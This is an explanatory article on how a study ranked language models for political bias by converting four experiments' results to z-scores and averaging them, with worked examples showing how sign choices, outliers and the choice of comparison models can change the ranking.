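# Combining several measurements of political bias in language models into one ranking with z-scores

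## The four experiments and the models they were run on

Political bias in a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Gemini, is a consistent lean towards one political side in the text it produces. Researchers measure it by giving the model a political quiz written for people, counting partisan phrases in its prose, or having a second model grade its answers. Each method produces a number, but the units differ, so adding the numbers together would not give a meaningful total.

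The results of two tests of OpenAI's models from autumn 2026 can't be averaged directly, because one test produced scores on a seven-point scale and the other produced percentages. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), two AI judges graded ChatGPT's answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reported on a test in which the research group Convovo made models recommend a candidate in 479 American races. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in about 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate.

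Even two tests of the same type can use different scales. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models. The models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and −11.43 on the left–right axis of the Political Coordinates Test. These averages can't be compared directly, because the first test runs from −10 to +10 and the second from −100 to +100.

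The mean of a set of scores is their ordinary average. The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. If four models score −1, −3, −3 and −5, the mean is −3, the squared distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 2, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. Among Rozado's 24 models, the standard deviation was 1.74 on the Political Compass axis and 10.68 on the Political Coordinates axis. A model two points to the left of the average is therefore more than one standard deviation from it on the first test, but only about a fifth of one on the second.

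A year later, Rozado used these two statistics to combine four different experiments into one ranking. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published the study in January 2025, and a second version followed as a preprint in March. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) covers 28 models and ranks 20 of them.

### The models and their texts

Six of the 28 are base models. A base model has been trained only to continue text from raw web documents. It follows instructions badly, so companies seldom offer one to the public.

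Twenty of the models are conversational. Developers make such models by training a base model further on examples of instructions being followed well, and often also on feedback about its answers. Five are Llama models from Meta, four are from Google, three each are from Anthropic and OpenAI, two are from Mistral AI, and one each is from xAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Grok.

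The last two, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, are ideologically tuned models that Rozado made for earlier work. He further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on slanted writing. The left-wing version got 34,434 snippets, about 7.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. The right-wing version got 31,848 snippets, about 6.8 million tokens, from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. Both also got synthetic answers with the intended slant. Rozado included the pair for contrast, but they also help check the experiments. Their lean is known in advance, so an experiment that could not tell them apart would be suspect.

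Three of the four experiments use text that Rozado prompted the models to write. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics, such as immigration and housing, for a total of 810 texts. Each model also wrote 15 short pieces on each of 290 public figures, which adds 4,350 texts.

### Experiment 1: partisan vocabulary

The idea behind the first experiment comes from research on newspapers. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) observed that the two American parties use different words for the same thing. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that writes "estate tax" therefore sounds like a Democrat on that point.

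Rozado built his word list from the Congressional Record of 2010 to 2022. He counted every two-word term, after removing very common words, and scored each term with a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = (R·d − D·r)² / [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

Here R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the term, and r and d are the numbers of times they used all other terms. The statistic is zero when both parties use the term at the same rate. It grows with the gap between the rates and with how often the term occurs. Frequency matters because, as Gentzkow and Shapiro point out, a plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would favour phrases that one party said once and the other never. To remove congressional jargon, Rozado kept only terms that were reasonably frequent in a sample of *New York Times* articles, then took the top 1,000 for each party. The Democratic list includes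 "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican list includes "southern border" and "job creators".

The next step compares a model's use of the 2,000 terms with each party's use of them, by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. Write down what share of all uses each term has in the first text, and do the same for the second. Average the two lists to get a midpoint. The divergence is the mean of how far each list departs from that midpoint:

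JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no term in common. A model's raw score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans. A negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two terms, and a model writes "estate tax" 70% of the time and "death tax" 30%. In the 2005 counts above, the Democratic shares are about 85% and 15%, and the Republican shares are about 11% and 89%. The model's divergence is 0.023 from the Democrats and 0.281 from the Republicans, so its raw score is 0.023 − 0.281 = −0.258. The score has no natural unit. It can range from −1 to +1, but it reaches either end only if a model matches one party exactly and shares no term with the other.

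Rozado checked the method on a million articles published by 48 news outlets between 2017 and 2023. The outlets' scores correlated at 0.80 with their ratings from AllSides, a company that grades media from left to right. In the Manhattan Institute version, Rozado adds that two other ways of measuring the distance gave similar results. This is good support for the method on news prose, and stronger than the support for the original index, which correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of newspapers.

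It is weaker support for essays by language models, which are a different kind of text. Phrase counts reflect a text's topic as well as its political leaning. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because it was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean, largely due to the single phrase "African American". A close variant, "African Americans", is on Rozado's Democratic list. Since all 28 models wrote on the same topics, this problem probably affects comparisons of how far left the models lean less than it affects the claim that any one of them leans left.

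### Experiment 2: policy recommendations

For the second experiment, Rozado had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini label each of the policy recommendations, which were also part of the text for the first experiment, as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left counts as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, and the raw score is the average over all the topics. If 500 of a model's 810 texts were left-leaning, 270 centrist and 40 right-leaning, it would score (40 − 500)/810, or −0.57. The possible range is −1 to +1, as in the vocabulary experiment, but here the score is the share of right-leaning texts minus the share of left-leaning ones.

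This score depends on how gpt-4o-mini distinguishes left from centre. Rozado had used the same labeller before, and he defends it in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* with evidence that the best models annotate text about as well as people do. In the 2024 study, he compared an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, with his own judgement on an easier task, which was matching a model's reply to one of a quiz's permitted answers. It agreed with him on 93% of a sample from conversational models, but on only 56% of a sample from base models, whose replies were often incoherent. Labels on base models' essays are probably less reliable too.

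### Experiment 3: sentiment towards public figures

The 290 figures in the third experiment are American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. Rozado took the journalists from a *Politico* list and used Wikipedia to sort the other figures into left and right. The prompts were neutral requests, such as asking for the most important facts about the person. The same gpt-4o-mini then marked each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards its subject.

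Averaging gives each model two scores between −1 and +1, one for left-of-centre figures and one for right-of-centre figures. The politically relevant measure is the right score minus the left score, which can range from −2 to +2. A negative value means the model wrote more positively about the left-of-centre figures. The design cannot separate a model's preferences from the politicians' records, since an accurate text about a scandal will read as negative whoever writes it. As with the topics, though, every model was given the same list of people.

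### Experiment 4: political orientation tests

The fourth experiment uses the traditional method of giving models political orientation tests. Rozado gave every model three online tests ten times each, the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. Each test places the test-taker on an economic axis and a social one. He asked each question separately, adding neutral phrases before and after it that pushed the model to pick a permitted answer, and used gpt-3.5-turbo to identify which answer it had picked. He first gave base models a few sample questions with answers as examples. He then rescaled the three tests to a common range and averaged them into one economic and one social score, with negative scores meaning left of centre.

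Like the sentiment experiment, this one gives two numbers for each model. Rozado does not explain how he turned either pair into the single number needed for the combined ranking.

Rozado relied on tests of this kind in 2024, but by 2025 he no longer thought they were enough. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from four options, so the political lean a model shows on these tests may differ from the one it shows in ordinary use. Some models also often fail to give a valid answer. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 gave an invalid reply 33% of the time, mostly by saying that it had no political preferences, and Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times until he got a usable answer. For base models, the invalid share averaged 42%.

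A test's makers also decide where its centre lies, and they don't all agree. One of the 11 tests from 2024, the Nolan Test, put most of the models in the middle, while nearly all the others put them on the left. Rozado called it an outlier that deserved more study. He left it out of the fourth experiment and kept three tests that had all placed the models to the left on their economic or left–right axis. Including the Nolan Test would probably have made the models look less left-leaning in that experiment.

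When Rozado ran the same test repeatedly on conversational models in 2024, the standard deviation of a model's score was typically only 6.7% of its mean. This answers another criticism, that a model's answers vary so much between runs that the test results are no better than random. A stable score can still be misleading, though, if the test's centre is badly placed.

### Results for each class of model

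| Experiment | Conversational models | Base models | Ideologically tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan vocabulary | All closer to Democrats | Closer to Democrats, much more mildly | LeftwingGPT strongly Democratic, RightwingGPT slightly Republican |
| Policy recommendations | All mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, generally more mildly | Mostly as intended |
| Sentiment | Generally warmer towards left-of-centre figures | Same direction, much more mildly | As intended |
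| Orientation tests | Left of centre on both axes, on average | Close to the centre | As intended |

The conversational models lean left in every row. The two tuned models fall on opposite sides in every row, which is some evidence that each experiment picks up political differences. The base models are near the centre on the orientation tests and slightly to the left in the other experiments.

RightwingGPT's weak score on vocabulary is the oddest result. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme of the two models. Alternatively, the Democratic terms ("health insurance", "domestic violence") may be more common in everyday English than the Republican ones ("balanced budget", "marine corps"), so that almost any ordinary prose leans Democratic on this measure. He could not tell which explanation is right, because there is no agreed sample of everyday language to compare with.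 If it is the second, some of the leftward lean in that row comes from the word list.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors do not always behave the same way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash ranked as the most biased conversational models in Rozado's combined ranking. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases in a 2026 *Washington Post* test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, in which most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and Grok was the exception.

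Grok seems to have moved furthest. The version Rozado tested leaned moderately left, but 林 reports that in the Convovo test of October 2026, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in about 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate. That figure depends on the method. When the researchers switched off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok declined all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races.

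## From four results to one score and one rank

To combine the four experiments, Rozado first converted each model's result in each experiment into a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. He then took the mean of each model's four z-scores and sorted the models by it. Rankings in other fields often work the same way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries on matters such as innovation, lists z-scores among nine ways to put different kinds of measurements on a common scale.

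### The procedure

1. Reduce each experiment to one raw score per model.
2. Align the signs, so that a negative score means left-leaning in every experiment. If an experiment runs the other way, multiply its scores by −1.
3. Choose a reference population of models. For each experiment, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of that population's raw scores.
4. Convert each raw score x into a z-score: z = (x − μ)/σ.
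5. Average each model's z-scores over the K experiments to get its composite score: C = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)/K.
6. Sort the models by C. The highest composite belongs to the least left-leaning model and the lowest to the most left-leaning.

A model with a z-score of −1 is one standard deviation to the left of the reference population's average, whatever units the experiment used. The composite is a mean of z-scores, so it is also in standard deviations.

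The second step, flipping signs so that a high value means the same thing on every measure, is easy to overlook. Domínguez-Torreiro's *Step 4 Normalisation* (2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates it with employment figures for 27 countries. A high employment rate is good and a high long-term unemployment rate is bad, and the two correlate at −0.74. Flipping the sign of the unemployment rate changes the correlation to +0.74, and a country that does well on both measures gets a high average. Without the flip, its good results would cancel each other out.

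### A worked example

This example uses four invented models, P, Q, R and S, and two of the experiments, vocabulary and sentiment. All eight raw scores are negative, so every model leans left in both experiments.

The mean vocabulary score is (−0.01 − 0.03 − 0.02 − 0.04)/4 = −0.025. The models' distances from it are +0.015 for P, −0.005 for Q, +0.005 for R and −0.015 for S. The squared distances average 0.000125, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.0112.

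The mean sentiment score is (−0.40 − 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.55)/4 = −0.375, and the distances from the mean are −0.025, +0.125, +0.075 and −0.175. The average squared distance is 0.013125, so the standard deviation is 0.1146.

For model P, the vocabulary z-score is 0.015/0.0112 = 1.34 and the sentiment z-score is −0.025/0.1146 = −0.22. Its composite is (1.34 − 0.22)/2 = 0.56. The same steps give the rest of the table.

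| Model | Vocabulary, raw | Sentiment, raw | Vocabulary, z | Sentiment, z | Composite | Rank, least left first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.01 | −0.40 | 1.34 | −0.22 | 0.56 | 1 |
| R | −0.02 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Q | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 3 |
| S | −0.04 | −0.55 | −1.34 | −1.53 | −1.43 | 4 |

P ranks first despite being third on sentiment, because its good vocabulary result makes up for the weaker sentiment result. Three models have positive composites, which means only that they are less left-leaning than the average of the four, not that they lean right.

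The ranks don't show how unequal the gaps are. P's composite is 0.01 above R's and Q's is 1.76 above S's, yet each gap counts as one place. If R's sentiment score were −0.29 instead of −0.30, R would have a composite of 0.58 and P would have 0.55, so the top two would swap.

Getting a sign wrong can change the ranking. If the sentiment gap in this example were left minus right instead of right minus left, its four z-scores would change sign. S would then have a composite of 0.09 and come second, even though it is the most left-leaning model in both experiments.

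### Why not average the raw scores?

Averaging the raw scores gives −0.14 for Q, −0.16 for R, −0.205 for P and −0.295 for S. The order from least to most left-leaning is now Q, R, P, S, the same as the order on sentiment alone.

The vocabulary experiment would have no influence on the ranking, because the smallest gap between any two models on sentiment is 0.05, while the largest gap on vocabulary is 0.03. You could assign the four vocabulary scores to the models in any order, and the raw average would still rank them Q, R, P, S.

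This happens because the standard deviation of the sentiment scores is about ten times that of the vocabulary scores, so a typical difference between models on sentiment far outweighs a typical difference on vocabulary. This extra weight is an unintended effect of the units. Psychologists face the same problem when they add up subtests. *The relation between receptive grammar and procedural, declarative, and working memory*, a study of children with a language impairment, used z-scores because a subtest with a larger standard deviation would otherwise weigh more in the total.

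### What standardising does and does not do

Standardising removes the units from the raw scores. If someone multiplies every raw score in an experiment by a positive number a and adds a constant b, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The new z-score is (ax + b − aμ − b)/(aσ), which simplifies to the original, (x − μ)/σ. An orientation test therefore gives the same z-scores whether its axis runs from −10 to +10 or from −100 to +100.

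Z-scoring also gives every experiment a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the reference population, so no experiment dominates merely because its numbers are large.

Converting results to z-scores doesn't change the shape of their distribution, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another only moves and stretches it. The z-scores therefore follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that many people associate with them, only if the original results did. In Domínguez-Torreiro's example, a few countries have much higher long-term unemployment than the rest, and the distribution is just as lopsided after the conversion as before. The worst country ends up 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, while the best is only about one above it.

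The OECD handbook notes that indicators with extreme values have a greater effect on the composite. With four experiments, a z-score of −3.5 in just one lowers a model's composite by 0.875, which could easily move it several places in the ranking. Anyone building a composite who doesn't want this effect can leave out the best and worst individual scores or weight the scores differently.

After standardising, one unit can still mean a different amount of political bias in each experiment. In the worked example, one standard deviation is 0.011 for vocabulary scores and 0.115 for sentiment scores. The composite counts these as equal because it measures each against how much the four models vary, but there's no evidence that they are equally large political differences. If all the models used nearly identical vocabulary and differed only by chance, standardising would still stretch those small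 differences until their standard deviation was 1.

The raw scores can have this problem even within a single experiment. Domínguez-Torreiro warns that when numbers stand for ordered categories, equal steps between the numbers may not represent equal steps in reality. The policy experiment's labels (−1, 0 and +1) are ordered categories of this kind. A model scores −0.5 if half its texts are left-leaning and half are centrist, but also if three-quarters are left-leaning and one-quarter are right-leaning. Converting −0.5 into a z-score can't recover the difference between these two models.

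Z-scores cannot show that one model is "twice as biased" as another. Moeller (2025), in *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs*, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. On one day in April, Italy had reported 1.87 times as many deaths as the United Kingdom. After standardising across three countries, Italy's z-score was 24.5 times the United Kingdom's. The ratio of z-scores is meaningless because standardising moves the zero point to the average of the three countries.

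Z-scores preserve the relative sizes of gaps within one experiment. On sentiment, the gap between P and S is 1.5 times the gap between R and P in both raw scores (0.15 and 0.10) and z-scores (1.31 and 0.87).

### Which standard deviation to use

The standard deviation has two common formulas. The population version, which the example uses, divides the sum of squared distances by the number of models, n. The sample version, which statisticians use to estimate the spread of a larger group from a sample, divides by n − 1 and gives a slightly larger result. Rozado does not say which he used.

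Using the sample standard deviation instead of the population one cannot change the order as long as every model has a result in every experiment. With n models, the sample standard deviation is the population one multiplied by √(n/(n − 1)), so switching to it multiplies every z-score, and therefore every composite, by √((n − 1)/n). With four models this factor is 0.866, and the composites become 0.49 for P, 0.48 for R, 0.28 for Q and −1.24 for S. With 28 models it is 0.982, so the values hardly change.

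This argument fails when results are missing, because n then differs between experiments. If one experiment covered 28 models and another only six, switching formulas would multiply the first experiment's z-scores by 0.982 and the second's by 0.913. The second experiment would then count for slightly less, and two models with close composites could swap ranks.

### Rozado's ranking

Rozado published the same order in both versions of his study. He describes it as running from the least to the most politically biased conversational model.

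| Rank | Model | Rank | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 1.1 2b (Google) | 11 | Llama 2 70b Chat (Meta) |
| 2 | Grok Beta (xAI) | 12 | Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) |
| 3 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (Mistral AI) | 13 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) |
| 4 | Llama 2 7b Chat (Meta) | 14 | Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) |
| 5 | Zephyr 7B Beta (Hugging Face) | 15 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) |
| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 16 | Gemma 1.1 7b (Google) |
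| 7 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1 (Mistral AI) | 17 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| 8 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 18 | Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B DPO (Nous Research) |
| 9 | Llama 2 13b Chat (Meta) | 19 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) |
| 10 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 20 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) |

"Least biased" is relative here. Rozado writes that even the models at the top have a moderate left-leaning tilt. He adds that he does not know what ranking a different mixture of methods would produce.

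A model's rank is hard to predict from the company that made it. Google made both the first-ranked model and the last two. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral and Mistral AI's Mixtral Instruct are tuned versions of the same base model, but they rank 11 places apart, which suggests tuning matters a good deal.

Size may also matter. Numbers such as 7b and 70b in the model names give the size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the smaller version always ranks as less biased than the larger one. The gap is widest for Gemma, whose 2b model ranks first and 7b model ranks 16th. One possible reason is that small models write less coherent text, which makes any political lean harder to detect. But Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter models in their families, rank as more biased than the larger models.

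Rozado left the six base models and the two ideologically tuned models out of the table, but he reports roughly where they fall. All six base models had less biased scores than Gemma 1.1 2b, though on average they were still mildly left of centre. He warns that their lean may look mild only because their incoherent writing adds noise, which weakens any measured lean. The two tuned models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, were closer to the extremes of the political spectrum than any other model.

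Going by these remarks, the full signed ranking from right to left would roughly be RightwingGPT, the six base models, the 20 conversational models in the order of the table, and LeftwingGPT. The two models with a known lean are at opposite ends, as they should be if the experiments work.

### What Rozado does not state

The formula z = (x − μ)/σ needs a reference population, and Rozado does not say which one he used. It could be all 28 models, the 20 conversational ones, or the 26 left after excluding the two tuned models. His wording suggests all 28, because he writes that he standardised "all results in each experiment" and normalised the results of "each LLM". But he could also have taken μ and σ from the 20 conversational models and applied them to the other eight. The choice matters because it can change the order of the models. In the worked example, adding a fifth model can move R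 ahead of P.

The first step of the procedure also leaves out how to combine the two numbers per model that the orientation tests and the sentiment experiment each give. On the orientation tests, this choice can change which model looks more biased. Suppose model A scores −0.7 on the economic axis and −0.1 on the social axis, while model B scores −0.4 and −0.5. B is further left on the average of the two axes (−0.45, against −0.40 for A), but A is more extreme by straight-line distance from the centre (0.71, against 0.64 for B). Distance would also lose the sign, so RightwingGPT would look as left-wing as LeftwingGPT. Averaging is the more natural choice for a signed ranking and probably what Rozado did.

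For sentiment, the obvious single number is the right score minus the left score, but it is unclear how those scores were averaged. A plain average over all 290 people gives more influence to large groups, such as senators, than to small ones, such as Supreme Court justices. Averaging within each group first, then averaging the results, would give the groups equal influence. Rozado writes only that he averaged the labels "across each model and set of public figures", which fits either method.

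He does not publish the composite scores. Readers can see that Grok Beta is one place below Gemma 1.1 2b, but not whether the gap between their scores is 0.01, as between P and R, or more than 1, as between Q and S. He also gives no error margins for the composites or the ranks, and his significance tests cover only the sentiment experiment.

Error margins could have been calculated, because each raw score is based on hundreds or thousands of texts. For the model in the earlier example, which scored −0.57 on its 810 policy texts, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.02 if the texts are independent. Texts on the same topic probably resemble each other, so the true figure may be larger. An error of that size could change a model's rank if the models ranked next to it have close enough scores, but the table doesn't show how close they are.

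Rozado gives the formula for the composite but not the numbers that went into it. Medical researchers have documented the same kind of composite more fully. *Subtle language deficits in WAB-recovered patients at 12 months after left-hemisphere stroke* averages the z-scores of three language measures, with healthy people as the reference group. It gives the formula, the means and standard deviations, a worked example with a result of −1.80, and a rule for patients who lack a measure. *Beyond translation*, a study of a movement test for schoolchildren, averages four z-scores and publishes the means and standard deviations so that others can reuse them. The OECD handbook advises builders of composites to document and explain how they put their data on a common scale.

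Some of the missing information might be in the study's data repository on Zenodo, an open archive for research files. Rozado says it contains the lists of public figures, the prompts, all the models' responses and the automatic labels. He does not mention composite scores, means, standard deviations or the code for the final step, so his description doesn't answer the open questions. The files he lists may be enough for someone to rebuild the raw scores, try each plausible combination of choices and see which ones reproduce the published order. But several combinations might produce the same order, so a match would not prove which one he used.

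## How the choice of comparison models changes the ranking

Every z-score depends on a mean and a standard deviation, both calculated from a reference population. Rozado does not say which population he used. That choice can change the order of the models through the standard deviations, but not through the means.

### Why the means cancel

Write xᵢₖ for model i's raw score in experiment k, and μₖ and σₖ for the reference population's mean and standard deviation in that experiment. With K experiments, the composite score is

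Cᵢ = (1/K) Σ (xᵢₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

Now subtract the composite of another model, j. The same μₖ appears in both, so it drops out:

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (1/K) Σ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)/σₖ

If this difference is positive, model i is further right than model j in the signed ranking. A different reference population leaves the raw differences unchanged, so it can change the order only by changing the ratios between the standard deviations. If every σₖ doubled, for example, every gap between composites would halve and the order would stay the same.

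A model that is further right than another in every experiment ranks ahead of it under any reference population, because every term in the sum is positive. In the four-model example, S is to the left of P, Q and R on both vocabulary and sentiment, so it always ranks behind them. Two models can swap places only if their order differs between experiments. Any two of P, Q and R can swap, because their order on vocabulary (P, R, Q) is the reverse of their order on sentiment (Q, R, P).

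All of this applies to signed rankings. The means do affect an absolute ranking, which orders models by their distance from zero, because they determine where zero is.

### When two models swap

P is 0.02 further right than Q on vocabulary but 0.15 further left on sentiment. P therefore ranks further right overall only when 0.02/σ_vocabulary is greater than 0.15/σ_sentiment, which means σ_vocabulary/σ_sentiment must be below 0.02/0.15, or about 0.133. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.1 for P against R and 0.2 for R against Q. Comparing a reference population's ratio with these three thresholds gives the full order of P, Q and R.

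| σ_vocabulary/σ_sentiment | Order, least left first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.100 | P, R, Q, S |
| 0.100 to 0.133 | R, P, Q, S |
| 0.133 to 0.200 | R, Q, P, S |
| Above 0.200 | Q, R, P, S |

When the four models are their own reference population, the ratio is 0.0112/0.1146, or 0.098. This barely falls within the range in the first row, so P leads R by only 0.01. Averaging the raw scores is equivalent to using a ratio of 1, so it gives the order in the last row.

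A similar test works with four experiments. Let A be the sum of model i's leads, in standard deviations, over the experiments in which it is further right than model j. Let B be the sum of j's leads over the experiments in which j is further right. Model i ranks ahead if A is larger than B. Suppose a new reference population multiplies the standard deviations by different factors, the largest of which is c times the smallest. Model i is certain to stay ahead if A/B is greater than c.

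For P and Q, the vocabulary gap A is 0.02/0.0112 = 1.79 standard deviations and the sentiment gap B is 0.15/0.1146 = 1.31, so A/B is 1.37. P stays ahead of Q unless the standard deviation for vocabulary grows at least 37% more than the standard deviation for sentiment. For P and R, A/B is only 1.02, so a 3% difference in growth is enough to swap them.

### Adding one extreme model

Suppose we add a fifth model, L, to the comparison. It has been deliberately tuned on left-wing text, and it scores −0.14 on vocabulary and −0.60 on sentiment. The other four models' raw scores stay the same.

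| Model | Vocabulary, z | Sentiment, z | Composite with L | Composite without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| R | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| P | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| S | 0.17 | −0.95 | −0.39 | −1.43 |
| L | −1.95 | −1.32 | −1.64 | – |

The top three are now in reverse order. P had ranked as the least left-leaning of the four models and is now third, behind R and Q. This is a rank reversal, because the order of P, Q and R has changed even though nothing about the models themselves has.

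L has this effect because it is far more unusual on vocabulary than on sentiment. If n models have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a new model arrives with raw score x, the new variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

σ′² = nσ²/(n + 1) + n(x − μ)²/(n + 1)²

The first term is the old variance, scaled down slightly because there is one more model. The second grows with the square of the new model's distance from the old mean. For L on vocabulary, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.002116, so about 95% of the new variance comes from L's distance. On sentiment, they are 0.0105 and 0.0081. The vocabulary standard deviation rises from 0.011 to 0.047, a factor of 4.2, while the sentiment standard deviation rises from 0.115 to 0.136, a factor of 1.2. The ratio of the vocabulary standard deviation to the sentiment one therefore rises from 0.098 to 0.345, past all three thresholds.

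Adding L shrinks the vocabulary differences among the other models, as measured in standard deviations. P's vocabulary score was 2.7 standard deviations to the right of S's before L was added and 0.6 afterwards. P loses the most from this change because its vocabulary score had put it in first place.

By the formula, adding a model increases the standard deviation only if the model's score is more than √((n + 1)/n) standard deviations from the mean, with both measured before the model is added. This threshold is 1.12 for a group of four and 1.02 for a group of 27. A model closer to the mean reduces the standard deviation. A model that is typical in one experiment and unusual in another therefore lowers the standard deviation in the first and raises it in the second, and both changes move the ratio between them in the same direction.

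### How extreme a z-score can be

L's vocabulary score is more than three times that of the next most left-leaning model, yet its z-scores in the table look unremarkable. On vocabulary, L is 10.3 standard deviations to the left when measured against the other four models alone, but its z-score is −1.95 when the reference population includes L itself.

In a population of n models, no z-score can be further from zero than √(n − 1). To see why, suppose one model's deviation from the mean is a. The deviations of the other n − 1 models must then add up to −a, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at a²/(n − 1), when they are all equal. The sum of all the squared deviations is therefore at least a² + a²/(n − 1), or a²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n gives a variance σ² of at least a²/(n − 1), so |a|/σ can't exceed √(n − 1).

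The limit on a z-score's size is 2 with five models, which L has almost reached, and about 5.2 with 28 models. As a model becomes more extreme, its own z-score soon levels off, and becoming more extreme after that mostly moves the other models' z-scores closer together.

Using a large set of comparison models reduces an outlier's effect but doesn't remove it. Adding a model 10.3 standard deviations from the mean of 27 others would still more than double the group's standard deviation.

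A ranking can include an outlier without using it to calculate the means and standard deviations. If L is scored with the means and standard deviations of the original four models, its composite is −6.12, and those four keep their original scores and order.

### What this means for Rozado's 28 models

The table compares the three plausible reference populations for Rozado's study.

| Reference population | Models | Limit on any z-score | What the standard deviations reflect |
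|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational models | 20 | 4.4 | Differences among models people use |
| Conversational and base models | 26 | 5.0 | Also the gap between the two groups |
| All models | 28 | 5.2 | Also the distance of LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT from the rest |

LeftwingGPT resembles model L on vocabulary, because Rozado found its vocabulary strongly Democratic and RightwingGPT's only slightly Republican. Including LeftwingGPT would therefore increase the vocabulary experiment's standard deviation and shrink the z-score differences among the conversational models. Considered alone, this would hurt models that rank well because of their vocabulary scores, as it hurt P.

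But the tuned pair would also widen the spread of scores in the other experiments, where RightwingGPT may be the bigger outlier. Policy scores cannot go below −1, and the conversational models were already mostly left-leaning, so LeftwingGPT had limited room to score further left. If the others averaged −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, LeftwingGPT could be at most 2.7 standard deviations from that average, but a RightwingGPT score of +0.5 would be 7.3 away. If something like this happened, the policy experiment's spread might have grown more than the vocabulary experiment's, and policy would lose influence on the ranking. Rozado's descriptions don't show which experiment lost influence.

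The six base models could matter as much as the tuned pair, even though none of them is extreme. If two groups make up shares a and b of the models and their means differ by g, the overall variance is the weighted average of the groups' variances plus a·b·g². With 20 conversational and six base models, a·b is 0.178. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 1 would raise the overall standard deviation to 1.09, and a gap of 3 would raise it to 1.61. An experiment with the wider gap would therefore have about a third less influence than one with the narrower gap. By the earlier test, any pair of models with A/B below about 1.5 could then swap places.

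The gaps between base and conversational models probably differ between experiments. Rozado describes the base models' lean as much milder than the conversational models' on vocabulary and sentiment, but only "generally" milder on policy recommendations. Including the base models may therefore have raised the influence of the policy experiment. This is a guess, because the effect depends on the size of each gap relative to the spread within the groups.

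As an invented example, suppose that on vocabulary one tuned model was 5 standard deviations to the left of the average of the other 26 models and the other was 1 to the right, while on sentiment they were 2.5 to the left and 2.5 to the right. Adding them would multiply the standard deviation by 1.36 for vocabulary and 1.17 for sentiment, so vocabulary would lose about 13% of its influence relative to sentiment. A change of that size would be enough to reorder models with close scores in a table of 20.

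Rozado's text doesn't give the raw scores needed to calculate the real effect. Anyone who rebuilt them from his archived files would only need to compute three sets of standard deviations and compare the three resulting rankings. Models that keep their place in all three would not be affected by the choice of comparison models.

### Several sizes of one model

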